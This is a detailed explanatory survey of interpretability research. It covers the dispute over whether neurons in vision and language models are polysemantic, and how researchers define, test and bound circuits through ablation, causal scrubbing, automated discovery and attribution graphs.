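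### The car feature in the dog neurons

The original evidence for superposition in a real network was a single circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, it connects to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, not to another pure car detector as Olah and colleagues had expected.

They found this surprising because the network had already separated cars from everything else and then mixed them with other things again. They concluded that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate". Representing cars with neurons that already detected dogs would let the network use one fewer neuron, and a later layer could still distinguish the two as long as they rarely appeared in the same picture.

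Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019 and is a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks they misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata says that they had thought the car was hidden in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve, but that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata describes the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, in which a network builds new features from earlier ones.

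Suppose a car raises four dog neurons by 0.5 each, while a dog raises only one of them, by 1. A later neuron that adds up all four and fires above 1.5 could retrieve the car, because the car's total is 2 and the dog's is only 1. If no such neuron exists, the car still affects the dog neurons, but the network isn't using them to store it. The weights that *Zoom In* described, from the car neuron to the dog neurons, are the same in either case, so the evidence that decides between the two readings has to come from the next layer.

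Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example. This gap is serious because superposition has shaped interpretability research for six years. It doesn't affect the toy models, but it removes the best-known case of an image network using superposition.

### Cammarata's figures for neurons

The essay attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons to the network's architecture and to weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

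Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which helps distinguish the two explanations. If superposition is the explanation, a small network with too few neurons to give each concept its own should put unrelated concepts on the same neuron. Cammarata found that smaller networks instead used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons.

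The evidence for language models is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function, often with minor related ones. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

According to a long footnote, these numbers shouldn't be relied on because they change with the layer and with how weak an activation a researcher counts. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations therefore adds meanings, though usually related ones. The automated tool also produces some false meanings. It listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic*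 neuron because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata still included an overall figure because early readers felt lost without one.

An earlier estimate was far lower. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. The two percentages measure different things, though. An explanation could fail the 2023 test by missing a neuron's weak activations, while the 90% figure concerns whether a neuron has one main function. Newer tools and models may also account for much of the gap.

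Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's response extends step by step to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" had nothing in common.

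This explanation is plausible when a researcher has watched the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata has for some neurons. Without that history, the explanation is too flexible, because an inventive person can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. A fairer test would mix pairs of triggers from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, then ask people who don't know which are which to judge how closely each pair is related. If the same-neuron pairs scored no higher, the interpreter would be inventing the associations.

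### Evidence from circuits, strength and output

Other work from 2026 also supports studying neurons directly, though much of it doesn't test whether each neuron has one meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values, then checked the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and doing the same with sparse autoencoder latents took a similar number.

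Part of the earlier case against neurons depends on what researchers called a neuron. Previous comparisons used the entries of the MLP block's output vector, which the block computes by mixing its hidden units. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better method for estimating each unit's effect. Their result shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but any of the 200 neurons might do something unrelated in another sentence.

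In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the strength of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%.

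They then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, they removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

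The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom resembles what activates a given neuron and a rare second meaning would hardly lower the score. Tigges and colleagues found one such neuron, which usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons write to the residual stream. An active neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires did not mention John.

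Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This tests superposition more directly than lists of what activates a neuron. If a neuron were part of both a cat feature and a car feature, its output vector would probably contain some of each, so it would add some of the car feature even when the input was about a cat. The result depends on how well their tool for reading output vectors, the J-lens, captures everything a vector does. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represented related concepts.

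*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers still assume that neurons are mixed. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) score every token in the vocabulary against a neuron's weights. For a neuron with one coherent meaning, a few tokens score far above the rest, which gives the scores high kurtosis. Their method uses this pattern to separate the concepts within a neuron's weights, without running the model on any text. In August 2026, another Anthropic team, Turner, Wu and Batson, stated as background in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that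 each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. Shone and Dunlap's article, which takes a different view, appeared three months later.

### Larger models and stranger texts

The first detailed reply to Goodfire's sparsity figure tested whether it held for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models:

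| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also questions the original measurement. The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if researchers rank all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not run that check on the model Goodfire tested and warned that this model's router behaves differently.

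These are good reasons not to generalise from 7.8%, but they have little bearing on polysemanticity. A large model might need 286,000 neurons because it tracks many things about each token and uses one neuron for each thing. The reply's numbers therefore don't fully justify its title, unless "clean" just means sparse. inneratom-ai does say that the study concerns the sparsity definition, and plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

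An objection about data is more relevant to superposition. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which texts its conclusions were based on, since interpretability is supposed to help people predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and new patterns a model has to learn from the prompt.

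Gibberish would be an especially good test because unrelated concepts seldom appear together in ordinary text, so interference between them is hard to notice there. If neuron descriptions became much less accurate when researchers deliberately put such concepts in the same passage, that would suggest the neurons had been sharing features.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). Linsefors believes that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

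Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that MLP neurons are packed with extra features. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. The fourth reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas one might expect it to find more if the neurons held extra features.

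Overlap is harder to avoid in the residual stream because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Suppose a model has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons and a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions. All 300,000 neurons write to the same 4,000 dimensions. Even if only a tenth of them write something distinct, that makes 30,000 output directions, and at most 4,000 can be at right angles to each other. On this view, neurons with clear, separate meanings would make overlap in the residual stream more likely. Cammarata could be right about neurons, and many of the autoencoders trained on the residual stream could still address a real problem.

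### Counting meanings

The published percentages are hard to compare because researchers count a neuron's meanings in different ways. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the "John" neuron, much as Olah and colleagues looked at images in 2020, will find password cracking and the New Testament and call the neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap look at what it writes and find one concept. Tigges and colleagues would ask which neurons cause it to fire and which use its output, so by their method it might have one mode or two. Cammarata thinks that little depends on what counts as one thing, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

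Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can also change whether it is classed as polysemantic. In the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues, each shared neuron has one feature on its positive side and another on its negative side, so the neuron as a whole is polysemantic, though neither pole is.

Researchers could make progress without agreeing on a count by removing a neuron in each context and recording which outputs change. For example, a neuron might respond to both dogs and cars. If it detects something they share, removing it should weaken the same outputs for both. If it helps store a car feature in superposition, removing it while the model processes a picture of a car should make later car detectors less accurate and reduce a false "dog" signal that other neurons normally cancel. If the car's effect on the neuron is incidental, removing the neuron while the model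 processes that picture should change very little.

That experiment tests one neuron at a time. To show that a whole MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, which Shi and colleagues call a packing degree above 1, researchers would have to recover at least 10,001 features from a layer of 10,000 neurons, for example. The two sides would first have to agree on a list of features, because anyone who thinks "Trump" and "MAGA hat" are one feature will count fewer than someone who thinks they are two.

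## What counts as a circuit

Researchers find out what a neuron contributes by tracing which units activate it and which units receive its output, and they call the result a *circuit*. The word has had at least four meanings since 2020. Researchers have developed increasingly precise ways to score circuits, but they agree less about what kind of object a circuit is.

### Weights between features

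In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of a network made up of features and the weights connecting them. The nodes in InceptionV1's circuits are neurons, or directions that combine several neurons, and the edges are the weights between neighbouring layers. Those weights do not change after training, so the circuit is the same for every photograph. The disputed link between cars and dogs was one such circuit.

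In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the word "circuit" to attention heads. They split each head into a query-key circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it copies from them. A circuit in this sense is part of a head's computation. Every head has both circuits whatever the model is doing, so researchers don't have to select them for a particular task.

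The forum question *What is a circuit?* raises another ambiguity. Researchers usually define a circuit as a subgraph of the network that implements a specific computation, and in practice they find one by looking for components that correlate with a task and then ablating them. But people also talk about circuits as sequences of operations on features. A subgraph is a particular part of the network, whereas a network could carry out the same sequence of operations in several places at once.

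### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tied the word "circuit" to a task. They studied how GPT-2 Small performs *indirect object identification*, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary".

The nodes of their circuit are 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An edge means that one head's output affects a later head, which the researchers tested by patching only that path. Some of the heads respond to the repetition of "John". Four *S-inhibition heads*, in layers 7 and 8, then send a signal that makes later heads attend less to the repeated name, mostly by marking whether it came first or second. The *name mover heads* attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

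Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John". To test a set of heads, they replaced the output of each head outside the set with its average over similar sentences that used unrelated names. They wanted the circuit to pass three tests.

*Faithfulness* means the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the model's score.

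*Completeness* means that the two still match after researchers remove the same heads from both. If $F(X)$ is the logit difference with only the heads in $X$ working, $M$ is the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. This test catches spare parts. GPT-2 Small has *backup name movers* that do little until someone removes the ordinary name movers, and a circuit without them could be faithful but not complete. The published circuit matched the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. A search for the worst sets, however, found some that affected the two very differently.

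*Minimality* means that for each head, there is a set of other heads such that, once those are removed, removing this head as well changes the score. All 26 heads passed this test, though the change was small for some. A backup head can therefore belong to the circuit even if removing it from the intact model has almost no effect.

### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers now often measure faithfulness on a scale from a model with nothing left to the full model:

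$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. The result depends on what "ablated" means.

Suppose two components add to a model's score for "San" in texts that end with "in the city of". Component A adds 2 if the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 if it is about the Eiffel Tower. Component B adds 1 in both cases, because "San" often follows "city of". A researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit for naming the bridge's city, and tests this on a text about the bridge. One test sets ablated components to zero, and the other sets them to their average over equal numbers of bridge and tower texts:

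| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 | 3 |
| A kept, B ablated | 2 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Faithfulness of A | 67% | 100% |

If the pass mark is 90%, the same circuit fails one test and passes the other. Zero ablation tests which components produce the whole score for "San", while mean ablation tests which ones make that score higher for the bridge than for the tower. Both tests are reasonable, but they apply to different tasks.

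*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found this problem in published circuits. Faithfulness scores changed greatly with seemingly minor choices, such as whether researchers ablated nodes or edges, what values they substituted, and whether the circuit distinguished between positions in the text. The paper concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Two papers that both report 87% faithfulness may therefore have found circuits of very different quality.

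### Causal scrubbing and automatic search

Redwood Research had already proposed a stricter standard in December 2022, in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. *Causal scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, tests a researcher's claims about what each part of a circuit computes, as well as which parts matter. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The procedure then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. It repeats this step, working back to the start of the network, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

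Suppose a researcher believes that the S-inhibition heads send *only* the position of the repeated name. Replacing their output for the sentence about Mary and John with their output for "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a flower to" should then leave the model's performance unchanged, because the repeated name comes second in both. If the heads also send the name itself, the model will do worse after the swap, which counts against the explanation.

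An ordinary faithfulness test can't detect this mistake because it leaves everything inside the circuit unchanged. The 26 heads would score 87% however their individual roles were described. An incorrect explanation can still pass causal scrubbing if errors in its different parts cancel out. Causal scrubbing also requires a detailed explanation before testing can start.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed that requirement by having an algorithm find the circuit. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. The algorithm works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on each edge with the one from a contrasting prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold.

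One test used sentences about a span of years, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year with a later number than the first. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds what people find. But under this method, a circuit is whatever the algorithm keeps at a chosen threshold, and a lower threshold would generally keep more edges. The algorithm also does not explain what the remaining edges do.

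### An illusion in subspace patching

What counts as a circuit can also depend on the choice of nodes. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP block in layer 8 comes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little to the task. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) nevertheless found a direction inside that block that appeared to carry the signal about name position. They called this an illusion. Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

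The original paper explains the effect with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1. Replacing the third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$, and the network outputs 5, as it should. The researcher could instead patch along the direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, which combines the first two numbers. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first number, so this patch adds 2 to each of the first two. The hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1$, again 5. This patch seems just as successful, although it leaves the third number, which carries the signal, unchanged. It uses a difference in the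 first number, which the output ignores, to activate the second number, which no real input activates.

To look for such directions in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger and others had developed. It uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answer when patched. They searched in the layer 8 MLP block and in the residual stream just after it, then tested the results on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference and how often it changed the answer to the wrong name:

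| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

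Patching one direction inside the block removes almost half of the logit difference, even though patching the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of that reduction disappears when the researchers leave out the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream barely depends on such a part.

### What the reply disputed

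In their reply, Wu and colleagues object first to this test. In the tiny network, everyone accepts that the third number carries the signal. The direction for that number is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part of it that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a direction that it should accept.

Their calculation depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. When the vector is rescaled to length one, the patch gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the failure worse, but in this network it removes the failure. The objection still has some merit, because the network has only one output. After rescaling, the readable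 part of any direction points the same way, so the illusory direction passes too. This test therefore can't detect the illusion in the tiny network, although the network illustrates it well.

The reply's second objection is that the effect is too small. Its authors had found directions in another model that produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time, so they interpreted a rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also pointed out that a patch could lower the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and count as reducing the logit difference by about 50%, without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

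The two teams agreed on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their directions in the residual stream changed 70% of the answers, and those in the MLP block changed 4%. They were more critical of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov's team had fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

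They also accepted that directions like the one in the MLP block are probably common. They saw these directions as facts about how a network arranges its representations, and thought researchers should want to find them. They praised the original paper for having "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward".

An explanation can only be illusory if there is a true one, and Makelov and colleagues had already admitted in their discussion section that a true explanation is hard to define. They also conceded that the MLP block might really contain two signals about name position that normally cancel out. In the tiny network, rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the signal. Their argument therefore assumes that the boundaries between heads and MLP blocks are meaningful.

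They preferred to call it an illusion partly because they thought such exact cancellation was probably uncommon. Their best evidence, however, was that an MLP block with random weights contained a direction with an even stronger effect. Since an untrained block can contain such a direction, finding one in a trained block doesn't show that training gave the block a role in the task. This supports leaving the block out of the circuit, and it doesn't depend on the disputed test.

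The exchange was unusually cooperative. The original paper thanks Geiger for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative", and the reply thanks the original's three authors for comments on a draft. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the original's conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* That version keeps "illusion" in its title, but its introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, which is close to the reply's complaint about facts.

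The conference version also has a misleading caption for its table of patches. The caption describes higher percentages as *less* successful, but the preprint gives the same numbers and describes higher percentages as more successful. The share of changed answers shows that the preprint is right.

### More than one right circuit

In an aside, Wu and colleagues mention the calculation $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two different ways. Keeping only the first term gives the right answer, and so does keeping only the last. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and neither contains anything unnecessary, so these two tests can't distinguish between them.

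Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem systematically. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where it means that the evidence and the assumptions single out one answer. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "one or the other but not both", and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out an explanation either, because more than one algorithm matched the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

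They suggested that a circuit may not always need to be unique. Any circuit that works may be enough for predicting or changing a model's behaviour. Uniqueness matters more for removing an ability, because deleting one of two sufficient circuits leaves the other in place. The results come from very small networks, but larger networks have far more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in them.

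A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), connects the lack of a unique answer with false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper notes that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. Under that standard, a researcher who reported the direction in layer 8 would also have to report what the same search finds in a random block.

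### A graph for one prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced another kind of circuit, which uses a *transcoder*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had shown in 2024 why this helps with tracing. If an earlier unit has activation $z$ and writes along $\mathbf{d}$, and a later unit reads along $\mathbf{e}$, the earlier unit's direct contribution to the later one at the same token is

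$$z\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}).$$

If the activation $z$ is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. Only $z$ depends on the text, so the product in brackets gives the strength of each connection for every text. Patching might show that a unit for Polish surnames activates a later unit in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would do the same. Transcoder units didn't seem harder to understand than autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents.

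*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP blocks with transcoders whose units can write to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. The result is called a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

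A match on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a second replacement for each prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and adds back the transcoder's errors. From this they draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active units, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Its edges are the linear effects of one node on another.

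In one example, the 18-layer model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt ends with an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate units that promote their first letters in the right positions, and these lead to units that promote "DAG". "National" has little effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph holds attention fixed, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

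The meaning of "faithful" had to change as well. With the errors added back, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so comparing outputs would always give a perfect score. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure *mechanistic faithfulness*, or how closely the two models agree when researchers disturb their internal activations. The effects of these disturbances on the original model were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

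### Replications by other laboratories

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint article on the method later in 2025, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme had released a public version for small open models. EleutherAI wrote separate software, and Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 handles spans of years. The groups reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret some others. People had also made more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia.

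The joint article describes several limits of attribution graphs. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show units that act like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the transcoder's training, which preserves information without preserving its geometry. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, the errors are so large that researchers can't follow the important paths.

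In one experiment, the researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This narrowed the gap between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 but did not produce a better circuit. The *replacement score*, which measures how much of the computation a graph captures, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

The replications show that other people can use the method and get similar graphs. They are weaker evidence that the graphs describe the models correctly, because every group used transcoders, and any distortion transcoders introduce would appear in all the replications.

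### Where a circuit ends

Each of the main definitions also draws the boundary of a circuit differently:

| Source | What one circuit covers | What decides where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Any input | The researchers' choice of features |
| Wang and colleagues | One kind of sentence | Tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
| Conmy and colleagues | One set of prompts | A threshold for the effect of each edge |
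| Ameisen and colleagues | One prompt | A rule for pruning weak nodes and edges |

The pruning rule typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes in an attribution graph and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a different cutoff would leave a different circuit. Tracing the network's own neurons, as Cammarata prefers, avoids the transcoder, but researchers still have to decide which neurons to include.

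The indirect-object circuit shows why the cutoff is hard to choose. Wu and colleagues examined the heads in layer 8 and found that leaving out heads 6 and 10 did the most damage, which agrees with the original circuit. But a direction in those two heads alone produced the predicted answer less than 20% of the time. The researchers needed all the heads in the layer to recover the full signal about name position, so the signal had no clear boundary.

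*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026), a LessWrong essay, argued that deciding what counts as a circuit is the main unsolved problem. The essay began as an attempt to explain training as natural selection among circuits, in which some survive and others disappear. Its author had expected to work out later how to tell one circuit from another, but the theory's predictions turned out to depend heavily on what a circuit is, and the obvious definitions didn't seem consistent. The essay suggests looking for parts of a network that training keeps or discards together, though it calls this proposal incomplete. This would at least base a circuit's boundary on what happened to the network instead of on a threshold that a researcher picked.

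Turner and colleagues have a more concrete idea for deciding which weights belong in a circuit. Units that share a small residual stream can have large weights between them even if they are never active together. A circuit that included these *interference weights* would contain connections with no useful role. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether that effect improves the model's predictions. Removing the irrelevant and harmful weights might leave circuits with a natural boundary, if those weights can be identified reliably. So far the researchers have tried this only in very small models.

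Researchers have made more progress on measurement through shared benchmarks. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets common tasks, models and scoring rules, so researchers can compare circuit-finding methods without each choosing their own ablation. One part scores subgraphs of components, and another scores methods that look for a particular variable inside a layer. Distributed alignment search did best in the second part, where sparse autoencoder latents were no better than neurons.

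Researchers who use the benchmark can settle disagreements about which method works best by running the benchmark. The way to measure a subgraph that reproduces a model's behaviour on a stated task, under a stated ablation, is therefore nearly settled. The meaning of "circuit" is still contested, because the same researchers may also use the word for the weights between two features or for a graph of one prompt, and the benchmark doesn't score these in the same way.

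Even within the benchmark, the choice of score affects what belongs in a circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues use two scores, one measuring how well a circuit performs the task and the other how closely it matches the whole model's behavior. The indirect-object circuit contains *negative name movers*, heads that make the model less likely to output the right name. A method should leave these heads out to do well on the first score but keep them to do well on the second.

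## The word "mechanistic" and who takes part in the debate

Researchers who study features, superposition and circuits usually call their field *mechanistic interpretability*, but they also disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Some use the word for a kind of method. Others use it for work by a particular group of people, so whether a study counts as mechanistic can depend on who did it.

### Four uses of one word

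In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word. The *narrow technical* use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, such as how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". In this example, some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that followed it. The *broad technical* use covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The *narrow cultural* use covers whatever the self-described mechanistic community produces, and the *broad cultural* use covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

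Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, reports high accuracy and stops there, without ablating or patching anything. The researcher might come from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, or from the alignment forums. The table shows whether the study counts as mechanistic in each case:

| Use of "mechanistic" | Probe by an NLP researcher | Same probe by a forum researcher |
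|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

If the researcher then ablates the probe's direction and the model stops predicting "San", the study also meets the narrow technical definition. It still fails a stricter version that requires an explanation of the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this version excludes most early mechanistic work, including the explanation of "ABABA", which doesn't cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern. Few researchers had adopted the stricter version by 2024.

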